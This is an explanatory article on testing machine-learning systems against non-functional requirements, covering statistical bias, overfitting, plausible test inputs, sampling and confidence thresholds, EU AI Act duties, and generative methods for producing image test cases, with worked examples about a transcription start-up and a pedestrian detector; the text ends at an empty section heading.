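# Testing machine-learning systems against non-functional requirements: plausible inputs, overfitting and statistical bias

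## Non-functional requirements and what a test of them measures

A non-functional requirement specifies how well a system must do its work. For example, a transcription program has a functional requirement to turn recorded speech into text. Its non-functional requirements cover how many words it gets right, how long it takes, whether it works equally well for all speakers, and how well it works with a bad microphone. Software engineers have studied non-functional requirements for more than forty years, mostly for programs that people write line by line. In machine learning, the developer instead supplies example data and a learning procedure that produces a model, and nobody writes down the rules the model follows.

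A test of such a model usually yields a number, such as "95% correct", which can be precise but badly wrong. Testers may use inputs that the system would never receive in use. The model may fit particular data so closely that it performs better on that data than on any other, which is called overfitting. Or how testers choose, label and count cases may push the result in one direction, which statisticians call bias.

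### Accuracy, robustness, fairness and safety

*Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025) describes an invented start-up that sells automatic transcription to researchers and conference organisers, and whose problems illustrate several non-functional requirements. The founder's models had beaten all rivals on accuracy, the share of correct outputs, on the test recordings academics usually use. Customers then sent in noisier audio, which raised the question of robustness, meaning how well accuracy holds up under disturbance. One customer complained that the service barely produced intelligible text for speakers of African American vernacular, which is a failure of fairness. Another found that the model had transcribed medical diagnoses wrongly and with high confidence, which becomes a safety problem if a doctor later relies on the transcript.

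Robustness is easier to define than fairness. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, defines robustness as correctness in normal conditions minus correctness after a disturbance. A model that handles 95% of quiet recordings correctly and 85% of noisy ones loses 10 percentage points, and the smaller the loss, the more robust the model. The survey found many competing definitions of fairness and no firm consensus.

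Researchers disagree about whether accuracy is a non-functional requirement. Habibullah's doctoral thesis, *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), starts from the requirements researcher Glinz's definition, "an attribute of or a constraint on a system", narrows it to qualities, and gives accuracy as an example alongside usability and security. In *Classification and Challenges of Non-Functional Requirements in ML-Enabled Systems*, De Martino and Palomba (2023) reviewed 69 articles and counted 30 non-functional requirements. They define a non-functional attribute as a criterion for judging a system's operation rather than a specific behaviour. Accuracy fits that definition poorly, because producing the right text is the behaviour that a customer buys from a transcription service. Zhang and colleagues accordingly class correctness as functional, and robustness, fairness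 and efficiency as non-functional. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) class every property that depends on the model's predictions as functional. That rule makes robustness functional, and would do the same for fairness. Their examples of non-functional properties are privacy and efficiency.

The dispute over whether accuracy is a functional or non-functional requirement matters little for measurement, because the number and its pitfalls are the same either way. Classing it as non-functional, as practitioners tend to do, is useful in practice because it keeps accuracy next to robustness and fairness, which testers often calculate by comparing one accuracy figure with another.

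### Why a learned system is harder to test

Kästner compares two functions. The first computes tax deductions from a person's income and expenses. Its description cites the relevant part of the US tax code and requires the income to be positive. A programmer can write the function from that description, and a tester can work out the right deduction for any income and compare it with the output. The second function is specified only as taking an audio file and returning the text spoken in it. This does not define how to handle a cough or two people talking at once, or how many mistakes are too many. Kästner points out that developers turn to machine learning because they do not know how to specify such functions.

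One wrong deduction proves that the tax function has a bug, but one wrong word proves almost nothing about the transcription model, since nobody expected it to be perfect. Ghamizi and colleagues treat errors as tolerable as long as their proportion stays within a statistical envelope. So the tester of a learned system is mostly measuring an error rate, and has to worry about everything that can distort it.

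The tax function can refuse a negative income, but a transcription model will take any audio file, including a symphony or a barking dog, and may well return text for it. A tester can therefore collect any number of failures, most of them on files that no customer would upload. Somebody also has to supply the right answer for each test input. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an especially bad case of the oracle problem, software testers' term for the difficulty of knowing the correct output. Companies often pay outside labelling firms for the answers. Because those answers are less reliable than a tax table, Zhang and colleagues rate false alarms among reported bugs as prevalent in machine learning and rare in traditional testing.

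Unlike in an ordinary program, a bug in a machine-learning system may be in the training examples as well as the code. There may be too few examples, or they may be wrongly labelled or unlike the inputs customers send. The same code can produce models of different quality when the examples differ, and a test result for one model may not hold after developers retrain it.

### What practitioners report

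For *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, Habibullah and Horkoff (2021) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in industry about how they handled non-functional requirements. Six of the ten were in Sweden. Their fields included medicine, cars and cybersecurity, and they had three to 28 years of experience. The interviews took place by video between December 2020 and February 2021. Each lasted about half an hour and followed a list of 17 questions, with room for follow-ups. Some interviewees did not know the term "non-functional requirement", so the interviewers showed them a standard hierarchy of software qualities. Habibullah and Horkoff acknowledge that this may have influenced the answers.

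All ten said that they measured such requirements or needed to. They said measuring was hard because of missing baselines, engineers' lack of knowledge, poor documentation, the cost of rigorous testing and the way measurements depend on the field of use. A safety expert in the car industry knew of no measure of safety for machine learning. The ten also disagreed on whether to measure the model, the data or the whole system.

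*Non-functional requirements for machine learning* (Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff, 2023) reported the interviews again and added an online survey. Forty-two people answered at least part of the survey between September 2021 and April 2022, and the authors analysed up to 30 responses per question. Respondents rated 25 qualities from 1 to 5. Among those in industry, accuracy averaged 4.67, safety 3.89 and fairness 3.11; robustness was not on the list. Of the 25 people who answered a question about missing baselines, 19 agreed that these were a problem.

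The 2021 paper covers plausible input, overfitting and statistical bias in two sentences, which the 2023 paper repeats almost word for word. According to these sentences, statistical bias exists, plausible input can be difficult to find, and overfitting of training data "makes measurements invalid". Neither paper adds an example, an explanation or a quotation from an interviewee. The meaning of "plausible input" is uncertain, although test input is the natural reading in a passage about measurement.

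None of the survey's 18 questions covers any of the three problems. The nearest ones concern rigorous testing, missing baselines and uncertainty, so the three problems seem to rest on the interviews alone. Two passing remarks also point to these problems. Interviewees listed the use of one data set for both training and testing among the general difficulties of machine learning, and one survey respondent commented that accuracy on a test set guarantees nothing about real-world inputs, which may differ substantially. Ten interviews and two remarks are very weak evidence of how common these problems are. They are better treated as leads, and the statistics behind each lead is well understood.

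More recent work gives no sign that practice has caught up. In his thesis, Habibullah still calls the measurement of these requirements underexplored. For *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues asked 22 practitioners in August and September 2025 which properties they tested or should test. Accuracy and closely related properties made up about 19% of the 128 answers. Latency and bias each made up about 6%, and most other qualities came up only once or twice. If people mostly test accuracy, it matters a good deal whether the accuracy figures are right.

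### The true value and the estimate

Every such figure is an attempt to learn something about inputs that nobody has seen yet. The operating population is all the inputs the system will meet in use, each as often as it will occur; for the start-up, that means every recording its customers will ever upload. The true value of its accuracy is the share of those recordings that the model gets right. In symbols close to those of Zhang and colleagues,

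A = Pr[h(x) = c(x)],

where x is a recording that arrives from the operating population, h(x) is the model's output and c(x) the right answer.

Nobody can compute A, because most of those recordings do not exist yet. Developers therefore divide the data they have. The training data are the examples from which the model learns. The test data are examples they hold back to stand in for the future. With m test cases, the estimate of A is

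Â = (number of cases where h(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / m.

The formulas differ in two places. The inputs xᵢ are the ones the tester happens to have, which may not resemble the operating population, and yᵢ is a labeller's answer, which may be wrong.

People can easily quote Â as though it were A. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report* gave the two quantities separate names for tests of language models. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Even the wider population may be very different from the questions users will ask.

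An estimate misses the true value for two kinds of reason, and a bathroom scale shows the difference. Suppose that a man weighs 70 kg and that his scale reads 2 kg too heavy. The readings also scatter from one weighing to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. The scatter is sampling error, chance variation that averages out. The standard deviation of an average of n independent readings is 0.5/√n, which comes to 0.25 kg after four weighings and 0.05 kg after a hundred. But the average settles at 72 kg. The remaining 2 kg is statistical bias: the difference between the average result of a measuring procedure, over many repetitions, and the true value. For any single result,

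estimate − true value = bias + sampling error,

and only the last term shrinks as readings accumulate. After a hundred weighings the man can be very sure that he weighs between 71.9 and 72.1 kg, and he is wrong. What would help him is a weight that he already knows, to put on the scale and check it.

The start-up can make the same mistake. Suppose 40% of customers' recordings are quiet and 60% noisy, and the model transcribes 95% of the quiet ones and 85% of the noisy ones acceptably. Its true success rate is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 85 = 89%. A tester who draws only quiet recordings will get about 95%. With 400 recordings, the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400), or 1.1 percentage points. With 40,000 it is 0.11 points. The larger test looks more trustworthy, but its bias is still 6 points.

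### Other things called bias

In everyday speech, and in much writing on AI, bias means prejudice. The glossary in Habibullah and colleagues' survey uses the word in that sense, for an algorithm's systematically prejudiced results. This social bias is a property of the system under test, while statistical bias is a property of the test, and either can occur without the other. The start-up's 89% could be an average of 92% for other speakers and 72% for speakers of African American vernacular, if the latter make up 15% of the recordings. A test that measures this 20-point gap accurately has no statistical bias, though the system has a social one. If the tester instead took all the vernacular recordings from professional broadcasters, who speak into good microphones, and the model scored 88% on those, the measured gap would fall to 4 points, and the test's statistical bias would hide most of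 the system's social bias.

Machine-learning textbooks use the word "bias" in another way when they discuss the bias-variance trade-off, which Ghamizi and colleagues mention in defining correctness. If the same kind of model is trained many times, each time on a fresh set of examples, bias is the distance between the average prediction and the right answer, and variance is how much the predictions change from one training set to the next. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship has high bias because it misses the curve however much data it gets. A very flexible model can follow the curve, but it also fits random variation in its training examples, so its variance is high. As with the scale, bias here is an average minus the true value, but it describes the learning method rather than the test. An overfitted model typically has low bias in this sense, yet a tester who scores it on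 its own training data gets a heavily biased estimate of its accuracy.

### Three ways for the number to go wrong

With the true value at 89%, we can calculate how far each problem from the interviews shifts the measured score. The first problem is implausible inputs. A plausible input is valid, meaning that a competent person can say what the right output is, and it could occur in the operating population. Whether it looks realistic is a separate question. If a tenth of the test files contain distortions that no microphone produces, and the model handles 39% of those files correctly, the score drops to 0.9 × 89 + 0.1 × 39 = 84%, which is 5 points too low. Implausible inputs can also be too easy, which makes the score too high.

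Overfitting nearly always inflates the test score. If a quarter of the test recordings were also in the training data, and the model gets 97% of those right because it was trained on them but only 89% of the rest, its score is 0.75 × 89 + 0.25 × 97 = 91%. That is 2 points higher than it will score on recordings from new customers.

Strictly speaking, both of these gaps are statistical biases, since repeating the test would reproduce them. The practitioners' separate entry for statistical bias adds distortion from how test cases are chosen, labelled and counted, which can occur even when every input is plausible and new to the model. The choice of an all-quiet sample, for example, made the score 6 points too high. Labelling distorts the score if the judge, the person or model that decides whether an output passes, overlooks half of the faulty transcripts. Only 5.5% of transcripts then fail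 instead of the correct 11%, so the score is 94.5% instead of 89%.

Gaps of opposite sign can cancel. A test with nine quiet recordings for every distorted file would give a score of 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 39 = 89.4%, which is close to the true value only by coincidence. If the developers then raised the model's success on noisy recordings from 85% to 95% and changed nothing else, the true value would rise to 95%, but the score would stay at 89.4% because the test contains no noisy recordings.

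## Writing the requirement as a measurable claim

No test can refute the requirement "the system must be safe", because it doesn't specify what counts as unsafe or how often that may happen. Making it testable means choosing the property, the part of the system to measure, the operating population, the unit to count, the metric and its denominator, the threshold, and the confidence the test must provide.

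In an invented example, a carmaker is developing a pedestrian detector, a model that receives images from a camera behind the windscreen and reports people ahead to the braking system. The detector must miss no more than 1.5% of pedestrians. On the roads where the cars will drive, 80% of encounters with pedestrians happen by day and 20% at night.

### The property and the part measured

Safety covers more than one hazard. A car may hit a pedestrian the detector missed, or it may brake hard for a shadow and be hit from behind. The 1.5% limit applies only to misses, so a detector could meet it by reporting a pedestrian in every image. The carmaker therefore needs a separate limit on false alarms.

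A requirement can also apply to different parts of a system. In 2022, Habibullah and colleagues judged which of 19 qualities make sense for the training data, the learning algorithm, the trained model, its results and the whole system. All 19 make sense for the whole system. Fairness also makes sense for each of the other parts, but repeatability makes sense only for the results among them. They reached these judgements by discussion and call them a starting point.

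For the pedestrian detector, the result depends heavily on which part of the system is measured. Radar may detect a pedestrian the camera model missed, and slow brakes may fail to prevent a collision even when the model detects the pedestrian. The model's miss rate is therefore a poor guide to the collision rate, which should be far lower and is much harder to measure.

A dispute about chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 involved the same choice. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported results for seven AI products. One in three answers that Anthropic's Claude gave to questions about voting was wrong or outdated. According to a November report by NPR, Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its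 developer interface, through which programmers connect their own software to the model. The testers said they had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's point is sound in principle. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024), the testers behind an earlier study of voting answers acknowledged that developer interfaces do not always give the same answers as the web versions. But a company building a voter-information service on the developer interface would want results from that interface. If the claim is about what ordinary users see, repeating the test on the web is the right response to Anthropic's point, though its strength depends on how many questions the testers repeated and how close a match "comparable" meant. This is easier to settle beforehand, by naming the interface, model version and settings in the requirement.

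### The operating population

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) use a kitchen knife to show why a test needs a defined population. The knife's maker cannot test the claim that it "cuts vegetables", but can test how likely it is to fail on a vegetable while someone prepares a meal in a private household in Europe. The same knife would probably fail at a different rate in a commercial kitchen or in a household in China. Nessler et al. accept that nobody can list every possible input with its probability, so they ask for a description of how to collect one random case at a time, clear enough that independent engineers would understand it the same way.

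If a tester of the pedestrian detector picks a random moment of driving and takes the next pedestrian the car meets, the sample will favour pedestrians on empty roads. Long stretches of driving come before these pedestrians, and a random moment is more likely to fall in a long stretch than a short one. It is better to choose journeys at random and include every encounter on them. The detector's own log leaves out the pedestrians it missed, so people or another sensor must identify the encounters in the recordings.

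The voting testers took their questions word for word from Google's top autocomplete suggestions. People type these questions into a search engine, but they may ask a chatbot something longer. The overall error rate also depends on which chatbots voters use. ChatGPT was wrong or outdated on one voting question in ten, and Claude on one in three. Their combined error rate would be about 22% if each answered half the questions, and about 12% if ChatGPT answered nine in ten.

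### The unit, the metric and its denominator

Suppose the camera takes ten images a second. One pedestrian waits at a crossing and is in view for 20 seconds. Another steps out from between parked cars and is in view for one second. The detector finds the first person in all 200 images and misses the second in all ten. Its miss rate is 4.8% if we count images (10 out of 210) and 50% if we count pedestrians.

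The requirement is about pedestrians, so the unit should be the encounter. The carmaker also needs to define a miss, for example as the detector failing to report a pedestrian within half a second of when a person watching the recording can first see them.

The denominator is then the number of pedestrians present. If a tester divided by the number of images instead, and 2% of them contained a pedestrian, a detector that never reports anyone would be 98% accurate.

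The voting results include several error rates, which differ in the errors and questions they count. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, but only 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had either a clear error or a misleading claim. An election official would probably care most about the 5.9% of logistics answers that could mislead a voter.

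Refusals also complicate the choice of denominator. For voting questions in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If 10 of the 68 answers to every 100 Spanish questions were wrong, the error rate would be 10% of questions but 15% of answers. A developer could lower the error rate per question by making the chatbot refuse more often. Incomplete answers are also a problem. States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google AI before the same midterms, found incomplete and inconsistent answers even though accuracy was improving.

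### The threshold and the confidence demanded

Nessler and colleagues argue that thresholds should come from a risk analysis. Classical engineering risk management takes the likelihood of a failure as given. For a learned model, Nessler and colleagues want developers to decide what likelihood is acceptable and make that the minimum performance requirement.

The carmaker would start from a tolerable rate of accidents and work backwards. Suppose one encounter in a thousand calls for emergency braking, and radar misses one in a hundred of the pedestrians the camera model misses. If the camera model misses 1.5% of pedestrians, the car would fail to brake in an emergency about once in 6.7 million encounters. This assumes the camera model is no more likely to miss people in emergencies, which is doubtful, since people who step out suddenly are both harder to detect and more likely to require emergency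 braking.

The threshold also depends on whether the carmaker sets one limit for all encounters or a separate one for the night. If the detector misses a share d of pedestrians by day and n at night, its overall miss rate is

0.8d + 0.2n.

A detector that misses 1% of people by day and 3% at night has an overall miss rate of (0.8 × 1%) + (0.2 × 3%) = 1.4%, so it meets the 1.5% limit. If the limit also applies to night alone, the detector fails, because 3% is twice the limit. A detector that missed nobody by day could miss 7.5% at night, or about one person in 13, and still meet the overall limit. A carmaker that finds this unacceptable has to write the night limit into the requirement before the test.

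A detector can also pass by luck. Suppose the tester draws 1,000 encounters at random and passes the detector if it misses no more than 15. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% would pass about 15% of the time. Demanding 95% confidence means that a detector over the limit must have at most a 5% chance of passing. A detector exactly at the 1.5% limit has a 3.6% chance of eight or fewer misses and a 6.8% chance of nine or fewer, so the tester should pass a detector only if it misses no more than eight.

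A detector that only just meets the requirement will usually fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 1.4% would pass about 6% of the time. The carmaker can build a better detector or pay for a larger sample, which would allow a pass mark closer to 1.5%.

The night limit is even harder to meet, because only about 200 of the 1,000 encounters would be at night. A detector exactly at the limit has a 4.9% chance (0.985²⁰⁰) of missing none of them, so a single miss at night means failure. With 1,000 night encounters, the detector could again miss eight and still pass. All these figures assume that encounters are independent, and encounters with a thousand pedestrians filmed on one street would not be.

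The carmaker can now write the requirement: "On the specified roads, this version of the camera model reports at least 98.5% of pedestrians within half a second of their becoming visible. This holds separately for day and night, and a random sample must support the claim for each with 95% confidence."

### Requirements tied to human performance

It is harder to say how much frost on the windscreen the detector should cope with. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose using people as the standard, so that a change to an image that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the model's either.

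To make this measurable, they needed a scale for how much an image has changed. The setting on a piece of editing software will not do, because brightening a dark image makes objects easier to see, while brightening a bright one makes them harder to see. Hu and colleagues instead used VIF, an established measure of how much visual information survives a change. Their score for visual change is

Δv = 1 − VIF,

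or zero if the change is invisible or improves the image. About 2,000 people took part in experiments on recognising cars in images with one of eight alterations, including frost, blur and noise. From the results, the authors estimated how large Δv could become before human performance suffered.

Hu and colleagues then wrote two kinds of requirement. For frost with Δv up to 0.84, the model's accuracy must not fall below its accuracy on the original images. For frost up to 0.91, the model should give the same label it gave the original image, whether or not that label was right. They checked 13 image classifiers against such requirements and found weaknesses that existing methods had missed. Many of those methods try only changes that people can barely see.

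This method is a good way to set a limit that would otherwise be a guess, especially for a machine that takes over a driver's task. But the accuracy requirement is relative, so a detector that misses 10% of pedestrians in both clear weather and frost satisfies it. The carmaker therefore still needs the 1.5% figure. The method also sets no requirement for conditions where people fail, such as an unlit road, though a carmaker may most want the machine to do better there. Finally, human tolerance shows only that a frosted image is a valid input, not whether or how often such frost occurs on the road.

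### Generating tests from a requirement

Once a requirement is precise enough, a program can generate test inputs for it. Much research has generated inputs without starting from a requirement. Ghamizi and colleagues analysed 30 papers on testing deep learning and found that 19 aimed to generate new inputs but did not improve the model on any requirement. Those 19 papers evaluated the inputs only by coverage, a measure of how much of the model's inner workings a test exercises.

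Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *RBT4DNN*, start from requirements of the form "if this condition holds, then the model shall do that". In their main example, if a vehicle is within ten metres, in front and in the same lane, the model shall not accelerate. They based this on a Virginia law against following too closely, which they interpret with the rule of thumb that drivers should stay two to four seconds behind. They deliberately made the requirement weaker than the law by choosing a distance shorter than the lawful gap and asking the model only to refrain from accelerating, not to brake. A model that violates the requirement should therefore also be breaking the law, though a model can meet the requirement and still break the law.

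A car travelling at 18 km/h covers ten metres in two seconds, so in slower traffic a ten-metre gap satisfies the two-second rule, and gentle acceleration may be harmless. A tester who wants every violation to count as a fault should add a minimum speed to the condition.

The method, RBT4DNN, first labels the training images with a fixed set of terms, such as "in the same lane", which software can do automatically. It then trains an image generator further on the images that meet the condition. The generator produces new images, and a program checks whether the driving model's output for each one is an acceleration of zero or less. When Mozumder and colleagues gave the condition to an off-the-shelf generator without this extra training, some images showed cars driving towards the camera car, and the height of the viewpoint shifted. They tried the full method on 23 requirements and four data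 sets, and the generated tests exposed faults.

They call their requirements functional, since each concerns the permitted output. A tester can use the same form for a safety requirement: "If a pedestrian is within 20 metres and in the car's path at night, then the detector shall report them." A single failure on a plausible image refutes this requirement, but it would not refute a 1.5% limit on the miss rate, because the generator produces images on demand and does not match how often each scene occurs on the road. Five failures in 100 generated images could correspond to a miss rate of 5% or 0.05% in use.

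### What a fixed test set can establish

Many developers test on a fixed set of cases, often a public benchmark that researchers use to compare models. Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that such a set can show that a product is fit for use. They argue that a score predicts future performance only if the test cases are independent random draws from a defined population, since nobody can draw at random from an undefined one. If a certificate with commercial value depends on a fixed set, nobody can rule out that information about its cases will reach the training process, even if only through what the engineers remember. Nessler and colleagues therefore want testers to draw new cases after training has finished.

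The demand for a defined population and random sampling is hard to dispute. The transcription start-up's 40,000 quiet recordings did not help predict its success on noisy ones. The objection to fixed sets is partly a matter of degree, because the problems come from reuse and exposure. If a tester draws 1,000 encounters at random, keeps them secret and uses them once, it makes little difference whether they were drawn before or after training, as long as the roads have not changed. Doms works for TÜV Austria, a company that tests and certifies products and could expect more work if every certificate needed a fresh sample.

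Nessler and colleagues accept that fixed benchmarks are useful for comparing training methods, since every method is tested on the same cases. They are also useful to product developers. A carmaker should keep a file of difficult encounters and rerun it after every update, even though those encounters are not a random sample. If the new version misses a pedestrian that the old one detected, engineers have a specific failure to investigate.

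Random sampling does not measure the risk from people who search for failures on purpose. Nessler and colleagues think testers can measure how a chatbot answers typical first questions, but can hardly predict what a determined user will eventually get it to say.

### Legal duties and standards

Nessler and colleagues complained that the phrase "sufficiently representative", in a draft of the European Union's AI Act, means nothing for test data without random sampling from a defined population. The text published in 2024 kept the phrase. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. Developers must also consider the people and the geographical and behavioural setting for which they intend the system. That comes close to requiring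 a defined operating population, but Article 10 does not require random samples from it.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article sets no threshold, sample size or confidence level, so a provider has considerable freedom to choose a claim that its system will satisfy.

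These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the act in July 2026, so readers who need the exact wording should consult the amended text. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new timetable. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028. In the 2024 text, Articles 10 and 15 do not bind cars directly, but the EU is to take their requirements into account when it makes rules for approving vehicles.

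European standards could eventually fill in the missing detail. Under the act, a system that conforms to harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover. The European standards bodies, which write the standards at the Commission's request, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management for AI providers, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

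Two ISO/IEC standards help with parts of the claim. ISO/IEC 25059, from 2023, is a quality model for AI systems that adds properties such as robustness and transparency to an older list for software. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, describes how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers. A carmaker could take a property from the first and a metric from the second, but would still have to decide which roads to sample and how many missed pedestrians to accept.

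## Obtaining plausible test inputs

To check its detector against the 1.5% limit, the carmaker needs a random sample of real encounters with pedestrians. Such a sample contains few of the encounters that matter most, because only about one in 1,000 calls for emergency braking. Testers therefore look for more inputs elsewhere or make their own, but it is hard to make an input that the camera might capture in real use.

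### Why plausible inputs are scarce

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of greyscale pictures with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each in one of 256 shades. That format allows 256⁷⁸⁴ different pictures, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, and almost all of them look like television static. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes the meaningful pictures as a tiny portion of the possible ones. A program that picks pixel values at random will practically never draw a digit.

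Real pictures are meaningful but hard to obtain. The carmaker would have to record about 100,000 encounters to get 100 emergencies, then have someone mark every pedestrian in the footage. In medicine, the pictures may already exist, but privacy rules can stop a hospital from sharing them.

An automatic search for failures tends to drift away from meaningful inputs. A digit classifier makes few mistakes on pictures like those it learned from and many on scribbles, so a program that searches for mistakes moves from digits to scribbles. The classifier still labels each scribble as a digit, and the program counts that label as a failure.

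### Valid, realistic, likely and label-preserving

Suppose a tester takes a photograph of a brown dog, turns the dog bright green and gives the picture to a program that names animals. Riccio and Tonella would count the picture as valid, because anyone can see that it shows a dog. The change also preserves the label, since the right answer is still "dog". But the picture is not realistic, and hardly any user would upload it, so it is not a plausible input.

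An ordinary photograph of a car is realistic but invalid for the same animal classifier, because no animal's name is a correct label for it. If a handwritten 9 is altered so that its loop opens at the top, the image may be valid, realistic and common, but it now shows a 4. A tester who still expects "9" will record a mistake when the classifier correctly answers "4".

People can usually tell whether an input is valid by looking at the picture, but to judge whether it is likely, they also need to know who will use the system and how. If the animal program is part of a photo app with colour filters, pictures of green dogs are plausible inputs.

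### Field recordings

Recordings from real use are the most plausible test inputs, because the events in them happened. The carmaker can replay old footage through every new version of the detector. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that this reduces the driving needed only if the recordings can come from earlier hardware. If the carmaker moves the camera from the windscreen to the bumper, the old footage shows pedestrians from an angle that no longer occurs in the detector's input.

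Replay also leaves out the effects of the system's own actions. When the new version brakes, the car in the recording keeps driving. This matters a great deal when testing the whole car, though little when testing a detector that reports people in individual images. To test the whole car, the carmaker can stage rare situations on a closed track, such as a dummy sliding out from behind a parked van. The cameras, brakes and daylight are real, but each situation takes time to set up, and the engineers have to think of it first.

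### Changing the pixels of real pictures

DeepXplore and DLFuzz are test generators that start from a picture the model handles correctly and alter its pixels. DeepXplore can cover a patch with random pixels, change the brightness of the whole picture or alter random squares. DLFuzz adds noise. Both search for changes that cause a mistake and activate more of the model's neurons. Because the changes are small, the tester assumes that the right answer stays the same and doesn't have to label the altered pictures.

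Riccio and Tonella object that cameras rarely produce such corruption unless they malfunction. This objection applies more to random patches than to changes in brightness, which do occur on the road. Riccio and Tonella also point out that the images these programs produce stay close to the originals. For example, if none of the carmaker's pictures shows a wheelchair user, adding noise to them will not produce one.

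### Searching a generative model

A generative model learns from example pictures how to make new ones. It generates each picture from a list of numbers called a latent vector. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress pictures into latent vectors and rebuild them. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates pictures while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, so it can turn pure noise into a picture. Small changes to the latent vector can alter style, pose or colour, and the result is usually still a recognisable picture.

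Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, searched all three kinds of model in the same way. For photographs of everyday objects, their GAN generated images with 150,528 colour values from codes of only 128 numbers, so the program had far less to search. But their diffusion model's code had 16,384 numbers even for digits with 784 pixels, which made the code larger than the image.

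Suppose a tester wants to find a 9 that a digit classifier misreads. The search begins with a seed, a latent vector from which the generator draws a 9 that the classifier reads correctly. The classifier gives 95% confidence to "9" and 3% to "4", its strongest rival. The program then makes 25 mutated copies of the seed's code z,

z′ = z + δε,

where ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution and δ sets the size of the change. The generator draws a picture from each copy, the classifier reads it, and the program calculates

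fitness = confidence in the expected class − highest confidence in any other class.

The seed's fitness is 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. A copy with 70% for "9" and 25% for "4" has a fitness of 0.45, so it is closer to being misclassified. The program keeps the ten copies with the lowest fitness. To replace the other 15, it joins the first part of one surviving code to the last part of another and mutates the result. It also limits each number to the range seen during the generator's training, which helps prevent unrealistic pictures.

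The program repeats these steps until the fitness of some picture drops below zero (for example, when "9" scores 46% and "4" scores 49%) or until it has done 250 rounds. If a round brings no improvement, the program doubles δ. With digits from the VAE, a tenfold increase in the starting δ cut the average search from 245 rounds to 63.

The fitness formula doesn't measure whether the picture still shows a 9. A picture that has turned into a clear 4 gets the same negative score as a 9 that the classifier misclassifies. Maryam and colleagues showed the resulting pictures to people and found that many labels had changed.

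Testers can make the pictures more realistic by pulling each code towards the average code. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied this for GANs, using the formula

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄),

where w is the code and w̄ the average. With ψ = 1 nothing changes, and with ψ = 0.5 the code moves halfway to the average. On digits, ψ = 0.6 raised the number that people accepted from 11 of 25 to 20 of 25, but a measure of how much the pictures differed from one another fell from 0.194 to 0.152. That is a poor bargain for a carmaker who is looking for unusual pedestrians, since those are the ones that a pull towards the average removes.

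It also helps to know what has changed in a picture. The method in Chen, Weissl and Stocco's *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) alters one feature at a time. For a program that detects glasses, adding glasses to a face changes the right answer, while altering the eyebrows should make no difference. If the output shifts sharply with the eyebrows, the program has learned a misleading cue. A second AI model labels which features are relevant to the task, so its mistakes carry over into the test. The features are also not fully separable, so changing the glasses may slightly alter the eyebrows.

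### Steering a diffusion model

The search above tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which instead calculates which change would help. A diffusion model first generates an original picture, say of a pizza. HyNeA attaches a side network to the diffusion model, and this network begins as a copy of parts of that model. The layers that connect the two start with all weights at zero, so the side network has no effect at first.

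The tester chooses a wrong answer for the system to give, such as "teddy bear". HyNeA then draws a new picture and computes a loss with two parts:

loss = difference in pixels from the original picture + cross-entropy.

Here the cross-entropy is −ln(p), where p is the system's confidence in "teddy bear", so it falls from 4.6 at 1% confidence to 0.7 at 50%. The pixel term keeps the picture close to the original pizza, while the cross-entropy pushes the system towards the mistake. HyNeA works backwards from the loss, through the system under test and all the denoising steps, to find how each weight in the side network should change. It then adjusts those weights and draws again. The diffusion model stays frozen so that it keeps its ability to draw.

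On three image classifiers, HyNeA needed about 17 to 25 evaluations of the system per test, while Mimicry, a GAN-based search, needed about 2,500. Raters also found that far more of HyNeA's pictures still showed the original object. But each HyNeA evaluation takes much longer. On one of the classifiers, HyNeA took 94 seconds per test and Mimicry 109, and on pictures of faces HyNeA was slower, at 221 seconds against 52. The backward calculation also requires access to the system's internals, which an outside tester of a commercial product would rarely have. The search in Maryam and colleagues' study needs only the system's confidence scores.

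### Editable models of the domain

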